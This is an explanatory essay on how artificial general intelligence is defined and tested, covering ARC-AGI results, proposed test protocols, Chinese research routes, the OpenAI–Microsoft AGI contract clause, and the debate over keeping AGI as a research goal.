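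At least some of the success came from learning during the test. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights, starts each puzzle with random weights and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of an evaluation set from the first version but only 4% on the second version, far below the systems with more preparation.

The games are better evidence of learning. The scored games are private and deliberately unlike the public ones, and players have to discover the rules by playing. GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that worked similarly. Its agents tested guesses about a game with short bursts of actions and recorded the confirmed and rejected guesses in files. The system scored 75.56% on the public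 leaderboard, and none of its weights changed in response to the test games.

Frieder also trained one of the submissions beforehand, using reinforcement learning on records of earlier runs. This is practice at learning games of this type rather than at the games themselves. A person who has played hundreds of video games would have the same advantage over someone who has never played one. In Chollet's terms, these systems did learn during the test, but with priors that nobody has measured. Their scores therefore show that they can learn new games in few actions, but not how well they would learn anything other than a game.

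The benchmark also has no test of retention after a game ends.

### A profile across ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues propose testing much more than puzzles and games. Under their protocol, testers first give a system a broad set of tasks for each of the ten cognitive faculties. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile.

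The tasks should be private, and an independent third party should check the tasks and the results. Testers should use several kinds of task for each faculty, because a system may do well or badly on one format for reasons unrelated to the faculty. They should also report how uncertain each result is, since the same system can give very different answers to the same question on different tries.

The protocol provides new tasks and a good human baseline, but no pass mark. A system above the human median on all ten faculties would be "likely to perform well in many real-world contexts", and even one in the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny. The protocol also doesn't measure how much relevant training a system had before the test.

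Learning ability is hard to test mainly because many of the tests don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues list learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition among the areas with "large coverage gaps". Many of the good tests that do exist are public, so developers may have trained their models on them. In March 2026 Google DeepMind was working with academics to build private ones.

Testers also have to decide whether to test a model alone or with its tools. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and because customers use the whole system. They admit it is odd that the same model seems more intelligent with better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Some tools also defeat the purpose of a test. If a system can search the internet, a history quiz no longer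 measures its memory.

The ARC-AGI games show how much this can matter. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6, which had solved an old problem in mathematics, did so badly on them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score tripled. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but the principle that people and machines should work under the same conditions also supports it, because the human players remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. The official set-up is still useful for comparing models from different companies, because all of them get the same software.

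### A test won by its designers' own system

In August 2023, Voss and Jovanović tested how well three systems could learn new facts. They gave each system 419 simple statements, some of which corrected earlier ones. For example, they said that Tina wants a dog and a cat, and then that she actually wants only a cat. After the statements, they asked each system 737 questions. Their own system, AIGO, scored 88.89%, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 35.33%, and GPT-4 scored less than 1%.

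AIGO scored by far the highest, but GPT-4's score probably reflects the limit on its input length more than its ability to learn from the text still available to it. The version tested could take in only 8,000 tokens at a time. If each statement took about 12 tokens and GPT-4 replied to each with a short sentence of about 20, the statements and replies would have filled more than 13,000. Many of the facts would have been lost before the first question, and the questions and answers would soon have pushed out the rest. Voss and Jovanović write that GPT-4 was "unable to perform the test".

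Claude 2's context window held 100,000 tokens, which should have been enough for the whole test, so its low score suggests a weakness at keeping track of many small facts and corrections. But the task also suited AIGO unusually well, because the test consisted of simple facts, relationships and updates, and AIGO stores facts and their relationships in a graph that it updates as it goes. A test of learning a writing style from three examples might have produced the opposite ranking.

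Voss and Jovanović also decided which answers were correct, using what they call a "reasonable human standard". They didn't give the test to any people, who would probably have found it very hard to answer 737 questions about 419 statements they had just heard. The reporting also seems loose, because no whole number of correct answers out of 737 gives 88.89% or 35.33%. They must have given partial credit or left some questions out.

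The test got some things right, since it used new facts and gave every system the same number of them. Voss and Jovanović also identified the main problem themselves. They wrote that an external party should ideally develop such benchmarks, so that designers don't test what their system can do instead of what it should be able to do.

### What a score reveals about the method

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, raises an objection that would apply even to a well-designed test. A general learner would pass the test, but concluding that a system is a general learner because it passed is a logical fallacy called affirming the consequent. Roitblat compares this to concluding who took the cookies from the fact that the jar is empty.

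He uses ARC-AGI as an example. A developer could generate all the grid patterns that fit the test's constraints and pay people to label the rule behind each one. A model trained on the labels would only be reproducing what people had worked out. No developer could actually generate every pattern, because even a five-by-five grid with ten colours has 10²⁵, but they don't need to. Training on millions of generated puzzles is a realistic version of the same idea, and it is close to what Chollet and colleagues think happened.

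Tests can provide evidence about how a system solved a problem, because different methods succeed on different tasks, though Roitblat is right that a score can't prove it. Suppose someone initially thinks a system is 99 times more likely to be using a trick than a general ability. Suppose also that a general ability would solve a new kind of task 90% of the time, and the trick would solve it 10% of the time. Each success multiplies the odds of general ability over the trick by nine. After successes on three different kinds of task, the odds favour general ability by about seven to one.

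This works only if the tasks are different. If one trick covers all of them, the second and third successes add almost no evidence. The Foundation saw this when researchers at Duke University built software to help models with three of the public games. On a variant of another game, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with the software. On a different game again, the model scored 0% with or without the software. Someone who saw only the 97.1% might have concluded that the system could learn games in general.

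*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that a model can match people's efficiency in these games without having formed the same concepts. This difference matters mainly for predicting what the model will do on untested tasks. It matters less for a definition of AGI, because a system that reliably learns many kinds of new things can learn, whatever method it uses.

Roitblat also complains that benchmarks contain only questions with known answers, so they can't test for new insights. He notes that anyone who passed high school algebra can use E = mc², but it took Einstein to come up with it.

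### Physics as of 1911

Demis Hassabis has proposed testing for that kind of insight by training a system only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (*"It's Soon"*, Free Press Journal, October 2026).

The test is appealing because it controls what the system knows, since researchers could in principle list every text in a collection that stops at 1911. The problem was also solvable by then. Einstein had already published special relativity and had argued that gravity bends light. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts.

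In practice it would be hard to keep the later answer out of the training data. Old books often survive in later editions with modern introductions and footnotes, and a few misdated pages could be enough to reveal it. The researchers know the answer and could give it away. If they asked the system to describe gravity as curved space, they would have done much of Einstein's work for it. They would also have to limit the number of theories it could submit, because if one theory out of a thousand was right, part of the insight would belong to the physicist who picked it out.

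The result would also be hard to interpret. A failure might only mean that too little text survives from before 1911 to train a strong model. It would be weak evidence about human-level intelligence, since almost no human could have derived general relativity either. A success would be extraordinary, but it would be a single result in a field with unusually clear mathematics. The experiment would also test reasoning more than learning, because the system would get no new information after training.

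Some of these problems would shrink if researchers used many cut-off dates and many discoveries, including some in biology and geology. They could then measure how often a system finds the right theory and how often it confidently proposes a wrong one.

AI has already solved some famous open problems. Faisal mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. But Riemann had stated that problem in 1859, whereas in 1911 part of the difficulty was working out what the problem was. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to test something similar by including tasks that require new ideas in ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027.

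### A test of learning by watching

A test of one learning mode could meet all six requirements at a manageable size. Learning by watching is a convenient example, because testers can count demonstrations. An outside group would build a simulated workshop full of invented machines and write 100 private tasks of about 15 steps each, such as making one of the machines produce a blue disc.

1. The system tries every task without a demonstration. The testers replace any task it can already do.
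2. It watches a demonstration and then tries the task from a different starting position, so that copying the exact movements won't work. This continues until it succeeds twice in a row or has watched ten demonstrations.
3. On 20 extra tasks, it watches demonstrations of something irrelevant. If it learns those tasks just as quickly, it is learning from its own attempts and not from watching.
4. Two hundred adults from a representative sample do the same, with the same screen and controls.
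5. A week later, after other work, the system and the people try the tasks again without a demonstration. Both may use notes they made themselves.

The system would earn one point for each task on which it needed fewer demonstrations than the median person, and half a point for a tie. An average person would score about 50 out of 100. Luck could easily move that score by 10 points either way, so a reasonable pass mark for "at least as good as a typical person" would be 60. To pass the retention part, the system would have to remember at least as large a share of what it learned as people do.

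Suppose people still remember 80% of their tasks after a week. A system that scores 70 points and remembers 90% would pass, but one that scores 75 and remembers 10% would fail because it forgets too much, even though it learns quickly.

A developer could still prepare by training a system on thousands of simulated workshops. To check for this, the testers could add 20 tasks in a setting they keep secret until the test, such as tying knots in a simulated rope. With so few tasks, luck could move the score by about 20 percentage points either way. A drop from 70% in the workshop to 20% with the rope would be good evidence that the system had mostly learned how workshops work, but a drop to 55% could easily be due to chance.

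## How the choice of definition shapes claims about the route to AGI

People who define AGI often also recommend a way to build it. They usually argue that AGI requires a certain ability, that current systems lack it, and that researchers should therefore work on a particular method of supplying it. Even when the first two claims are right, the conclusion may not follow, because another method might also work. For example, researchers could add a new component to a system or train the existing system further. The better choice depends on how quickly the existing system would learn the ability, which a definition of AGI doesn't settle.

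### One missing ability, two routes

Voss and Khoja both think that language models' most important weakness is that they don't keep learning after training. Voss concludes that these models are a dead end, while Khoja thinks they may need only one more breakthrough.

In *The Secret is Out*, a plan that seems to date from around the start of 2026, Voss wants a system that can learn by itself any cognitive task a smart, educated remote worker could learn, with no extra training material, help or time. He thinks the most fundamental requirement is that the system check new knowledge and integrate it with its existing knowledge while running. He believes that statistical systems trained on big data inherently lack abilities like this and that "cognitive AI" can have all of them.

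In 2023, Voss and Jovanović had raised technical objections to the way language models represent words and ideas as vectors, which are lists of numbers. They argued that these vectors reflect which words occur together rather than features of the real world, that every vector has the same length however simple or complex the concept, and that the vectors stop changing when training ends. In their alternative, one large graph holds the system's concepts, memories and skills, and every part of the system constantly reads and updates it.

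Voss's company has sold versions of this technology to call centres and other businesses, and he puts the revenue at more than $100 million. To make the product reliable, its engineers added many hand-written rules, which Voss admits made it narrow. In late 2024 the company returned to AGI, removed the rules and began teaching the system the way one might teach a child. About half of its 12 staff are what he calls "AI psychologists", who write lessons and tests. According to Voss, the system runs on a single ordinary computer and has reached the language and reasoning level of a three- or four-year-old. He thinks no fundamental problems remain and that about 50 more people could complete the work on AGI in 18 to 24 months.

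This estimate is hard to assess because Voss gives no test scores and progress up to the level of a four-year-old may be a poor guide to the rest. His argument against statistical systems is also incomplete, because the lack of continual learning in today's products is not enough to rule out the whole approach. The vectors in most deployed language models stop changing after training, but Hope, the experimental design with weights that change at different speeds, is also a statistical neural network, and it kept learning after its initial training. Hope was small, though, so it doesn't prove that a language model could learn for years on the job.

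Khoja and Hiscott asked how large an advance each missing ability would need. They distinguished "business-as-usual" engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and "paradigm shifts" on the scale of the pretrained transformer. They put nearly all the gaps between GPT-5 and a well-educated adult in the first group. On one test of spatial reasoning, for example, GPT-4o had scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while people averaged 88.9%. Only continual learning seemed to them to need a breakthrough, probably a standard one. They quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had suggested that a model might update its weights while reading its input.

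Some of these judgements have better support than others. The spatial scores were rising quickly, so it was reasonable to expect ordinary engineering to close the gap. But when models had to judge whether the events in a video were physically possible, even the best did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expected general progress to fix this too, although they had no trend to support that expectation.

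Khoja then forecast a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. If no such model has appeared by the end of 2028, these figures imply a 60% chance of one in the next two years (30 ÷ 50). His forecast is much more optimistic than that of Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had just said that AGI was about a decade away. But Karpathy wasn't using Khoja's definition, so the two may not have been forecasting the same thing.

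A year later, part of Khoja's reasoning looked sound. He and Hiscott had listed the ARC-AGI puzzles among the tasks where models still did worse than people, and by December 2026 a contest system had scored above 90% on the second version of the puzzles. But the breakthrough in continual learning had not visibly reached deployed models.

Khoja and Voss therefore agree about what is missing but propose different routes because they disagree about how far current methods can be extended. Resolving that disagreement requires experiments, because it can't be settled from either definition of AGI.

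### Small data and big tasks

Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher who moved from the University of California, Los Angeles to Beijing in 2020, starts from a different missing ability. He directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview for a Chinese state-run news outlet, reports three characteristics that he considers fundamental to general AI:

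- It can complete unlimited tasks, not just a predefined set.
- It can find tasks for itself, which Zhu calls "seeing what needs to be done".
- Its own values drive its decisions, instead of data.

A kitchen robot that notices an overflowing bin and empties it would meet the second condition, but one that empties the bin only on request would not, however well it did so. None of the three families of definition requires this initiative. OpenAI's charter comes closest because it requires high autonomy, but a highly autonomous system might still work only on goals that people give it.

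Zhu sums up his approach as "small data, big tasks". He wants a system that learns from much less data and does much more with it. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes language models as the reverse, "big data, small task", where the small task is predicting the next word. The "small data" half of Zhu's slogan is close to Chollet's idea of efficiency.

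He concludes that making existing models larger can't achieve general AI, and compares China's work on them to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Hannas and colleagues report that his reasons include that the models are impossible to interpret, may leak data, have no cognitive architecture and lack causal and mathematical reasoning. Models have since won olympiad gold medals and proved famous conjectures, which undercuts his point about mathematics. Leaking data and being hard to interpret are reasons to distrust a system, but they don't prevent it from being general, just as humans have general intelligence even though nobody can fully interpret a human brain.

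BIGAI's alternative is Tong Tong, a simulated child that Zhu calls "really the first AGI agent" in an interview reproduced in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI: a leading Chinese AI scientist's views*. Tong Tong's world began as one small room with toys on a table. BIGAI then added an apartment with a washing machine, a simulated family, a kindergarten and eventually a town, so that the tasks grew harder as the agent developed.

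In the same interview, Zhu complains that most people at companies who talk about AGI use the term to raise funds and attract attention. His own claim needs the same scrutiny, because his institute built the agent he calls the first AGI. It also designed the Tong Test, which assesses vision, language, cognition, movement and learning, along with how well a system follows five kinds of value. Voss and Jovanović have a similar problem, because they wanted each test, even one developed by outsiders, to measure progress against the theory of AGI behind the system. A system could do well on such a test while failing every test based on a rival theory.

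### Several routes in Chinese planning

Hannas and colleagues, who work mainly at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that many leading Chinese scientists had doubts like Zhu's, but few wanted to abandon large models. Huang Tiejun, a former director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, described three paths to general AI: models based on big data and computing power, "embodied" models that learn through reinforcement in an environment, and emulation of the brain. He thought general AI would depend on combining them.

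Government plans also mix approaches. In May 2023 Beijing's city government published a plan for general AI. Four of the five items in one section dealt with large models, covering algorithms, training data, evaluation, and software and hardware. The fifth called for "new paths", including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. In April 2024 Haidian, a district of Beijing, issued a three-year plan for embodied AI, but more than 90 of its 1,300 AI companies were developing large models.

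The research papers that Hannas and colleagues collected are weaker evidence of a search for other routes. The team reviewed 63 relevant papers and picked 24 as examples of Chinese work on the problems of language models. Several of the 24 try to improve language models, for instance by reducing the resources needed to fine-tune them, so researchers who expect these models to succeed could equally well have written them.

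The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". CSET's translator chose the second for Zhu's interview because Chinese writers usually use the term for broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human thought. A Chinese plan for "AGI" may therefore have a less ambitious goal than an English reader would assume.

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes the most ambitious attempt to put embodied learning into practice. It has two parts. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced a platform to bring AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. In 2022 a group led by Peking University, with Zhu as chief scientist, set up an institute in the same zone to build a "large-scale social simulator".

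The simulator is meant to model a city and its people in a realistic 3D environment, using data about individuals, groups and public services. By March 2025, one of BIGAI's laboratory heads had described a virtual society containing millions of people. Officials could use it to predict a policy's effects or monitor crowd movements. The AI is supposed to become more general by learning from this activity. Developers would also build in values, which Hannas and colleagues expect to follow the Communist Party's priorities.

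China's National Natural Science Foundation supports the same kind of research in its 2025 funding guide. It asks for "humanlike cognitive learning frameworks" in which agents learn by perceiving and interacting with complex physical environments. Wuhan's zone also has two brain science centres, which Hannas and colleagues see as part of the same policy of pursuing several paths.

But these are mostly plans and announcements. They show that Chinese institutions take embodied learning seriously, but Hannas and colleagues report no measurements of whether exposure to a simulated city has made any system better at learning. Even the Wuhan project uses a large model. The Institute of Automation's part of it uses Zidong Taichu, which works with text, images and other data and is claimed to have 100 billion parameters.

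Chinese companies that build language models are more optimistic about them than Zhu is. DeepSeek describes itself as a company "dedicated to making AGI a reality", and it built its R1 reasoning model through pretraining and reinforcement learning. Tang Jie, who founded the AI company Zhipu and designed several Chinese language models, takes a middle position. He believes that scaling "still has a long way to go" but doesn't guarantee general AI by itself. He also thinks human-level AI will require models embodied in the world. Geopolitechs adds that many Chinese companies have no shared internal definition of AGI, so a founder's remarks may be only a personal view.

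### Verdicts on the systems of late 2026

A performance definition can instead lead to the conclusion that nothing important is missing. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI had trained Astra in its largest run yet, on more than 100,000 processors. If that run produced AGI, there is little reason to look for another route.

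Journalists disagreed about what Brockman's claim meant. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) connected it to the definition in OpenAI's charter and said the company thought Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) used OpenAI's other wording, systems that are generally smarter than humans, and quoted Brockman leaving readers to decide for themselves. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026) noted that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI. *Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that ARC Prize also declined to call it AGI, although Astra's best set-up had scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's games.

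The table compares the main positions. "Inference" marks a verdict or route that someone hasn't stated about these systems but that follows from their definition or earlier statements.

| Definition | Verdict on late-2026 systems | Recommended route | Implied timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voss: learns by itself any cognitive task a remote worker could learn | Not AGI (inference) | A cognitive architecture, taught like a child | 18 to 24 months with about 50 more staff |
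| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten abilities of an educated adult | Not AGI, mainly for lack of lasting memory (inference) | Ordinary engineering and a breakthrough in continual learning, according to Khoja | Khoja: 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030, for a score above 95% |
| Zhu: unlimited tasks, some of them self-chosen, driven by values | Language models are not AGI (inference), but Tong Tong is | Small data, big tasks, in a simulated world | Already begun |
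| Chollet: efficiency at acquiring skills | ARC Prize doesn't call GPT-6 Astra AGI | No single method | None, since generality is a matter of degree |
| Goldfeder and colleagues: adapts to exceed humans at any human task | Not there yet (inference) | Self-supervised learning and specialised systems | None given |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most valuable work | Reached, in Brockman's personal view | None in the definition, but larger training runs in practice (inference) | Now, in Brockman's view |

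The timings range from "now" to no date at all, but they hardly conflict. Brockman could be right that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work even if Khoja is also right that a model with lasting memory is years away. An investor or a minister who averaged these dates would not get a forecast of any specific development.

### A definition in a contract

For several years a definition of AGI also limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights only to technology developed before AGI. The contract later became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition, which was almost word for word the one in OpenAI's charter.

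OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that this might give OpenAI leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. The charter's vagueness matters little in a mission statement, but here it could have led to Microsoft losing access to OpenAI's most valuable technology.

A later agreement, from 2023, also required the systems to be capable of generating maximum returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it depends on much more than the system's abilities. If three companies built equally capable machines and competed on price, each machine might do most human jobs without earning $100 billion.

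In October 2025 the companies changed the process again. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) announced, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Once the panel verified AGI, OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would end. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI.

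After seven years of trying to specify AGI, the two companies appear to have removed it from their current agreement, which dates from April 2026, and to rely on dates and a payment cap instead. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, interprets the phrase about technology progress as the end of the clause, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone.

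### Interest or belief

The close fit between people's definitions of AGI and their methods has two possible explanations. People may define AGI to suit what they sell or want funded. Or they may start with a belief about intelligence, such as that it consists of learning from experience, and derive both the definition and the method from that belief.

The contract is the best evidence that interests influence how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter has kept the same definition since 2018, while the contract's test for AGI changed as the companies renegotiated who would get the money. The 2024 Interconnects post *AGI is what you want it to be* argues more generally that people attach different goals and values to the term, and that no regulator or academic community has the authority to fix its meaning.

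The same post also contains a good counterexample to the interest explanation. In 2023 Microsoft researchers wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete version of AGI. Microsoft's rights stopped at AGI, so this claim went against their employer's interests. Brockman's announcement also fits the explanation poorly. Under the October 2025 terms, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, but he made his claim about four months after that incentive had apparently disappeared. He may have had other commercial reasons, since a company launching a product benefits from calling it historic.

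Voss's record supports the belief explanation. He published a definition based on learning in 2002, long before language models were competitors, and has kept to it while moving between research and commercial work for two decades. Self-interest may still have affected the details, since his later list of requirements includes the way his own system stores knowledge. Zhu's institute likewise began focusing on small data before ChatGPT made large models famous. But he now also presents the choice of route as a national question, arguing that the American emphasis on data, computing power and chips discourages other countries and draws investment to the United States. A route that needs less of all three would suit both China and his institute's budget.

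CSET's analysts aren't neutral either. Hannas and colleagues warn that companies with a financial interest in language models drown out debate in the West. They recommend that the US government fund other approaches and spend more on monitoring Chinese technology, their own speciality.

In most of these cases, people seem to have held the belief first and acquired a stake in it later, because they build careers and companies on what they believe. That stake makes the beliefs harder to give up, but it doesn't make them false. It is more useful to check the third step of the argument, that the method is the only way, or the best way, to supply what is missing. Voss's case is weak at this step whatever his motives, and Khoja's depends on a breakthrough whose timing nobody can predict.

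### Whether to give up AGI as a goal

If the term means so many things, researchers could stop aiming at it. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues proposed this in 2025 in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They argued that the focus on AGI makes six problems worse:

- People who use the same word wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- A vague goal encourages bad science, because researchers can't clearly test claims of progress towards it.
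- AGI sounds like a purely technical aim, which hides the political and ethical choices in it.
- A goal may win because of funding, hype or luck and not on its merits.
- Calling a system "general" lets its developers put off deciding what it should be good for.
- Many disciplines and communities have no say in what AI is for.

They recommended that researchers set more specific goals, pursue several worthwhile goals by several approaches, and involve a wider range of people in choosing them. This goes further than Goldfeder and colleagues, who also want to abandon AGI but would replace it with another single target.

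There is good evidence for the first problem. Brockman, Zhu and Voss all use the term "AGI", but a system that met one of their definitions could easily fail the other two. There is also some evidence for the fourth, since Hannas and colleagues quote Chollet's complaint that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". But a shared goal need not lead to a single method. China's planners have made general AI a national aim, yet they fund large models, embodied agents and brain-inspired networks. The concentration on language models in the West may be due more to their commercial success than to the word "AGI".

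The main reply to the proposal is that people need a shared target to measure progress. Khoja and Hiscott argue that forecasts of AGI are nearly impossible to compare because forecasters mean different things, and that a precise definition allows an "apples-to-apples" debate. Unlike a forecast of "AGI by 2028", a forecast that a released model will score above 95% by then can be checked in January 2029, provided that the examiners agree on how to test the model. Governments might benefit too, because laws that apply above a certain level of ability need an agreed way to tell when a system has reached it.

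This is a strong argument for precise measures, but a measure can be useful without being anyone's goal. Economists track inflation with an agreed basket of goods that no shop tries to stock exactly. Researchers could publish yearly scores on ten human abilities while most of the field worked on better medical diagnosis or cheaper translation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could accept this, although they would probably want more people to help choose the abilities.

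OpenAI's narrow threshold for "critical" cybersecurity risk affected the governance of GPT-6 Astra's launch in a way that Brockman's statement about the broader label, AGI, did not. Under OpenAI's written definition, a model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model that OpenAI judged to have reached it. As Fried reports, the company delayed the release for more safety testing and limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

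Narrow thresholds aren't enough for every decision or forecast, though. A government deciding how much to spend on retraining workers, or estimating how quickly AI might take over AI research, needs to know how many kinds of work a system can do and how fast it can learn more. That requires measures of both breadth and learning, whether or not anyone calls the result AGI.
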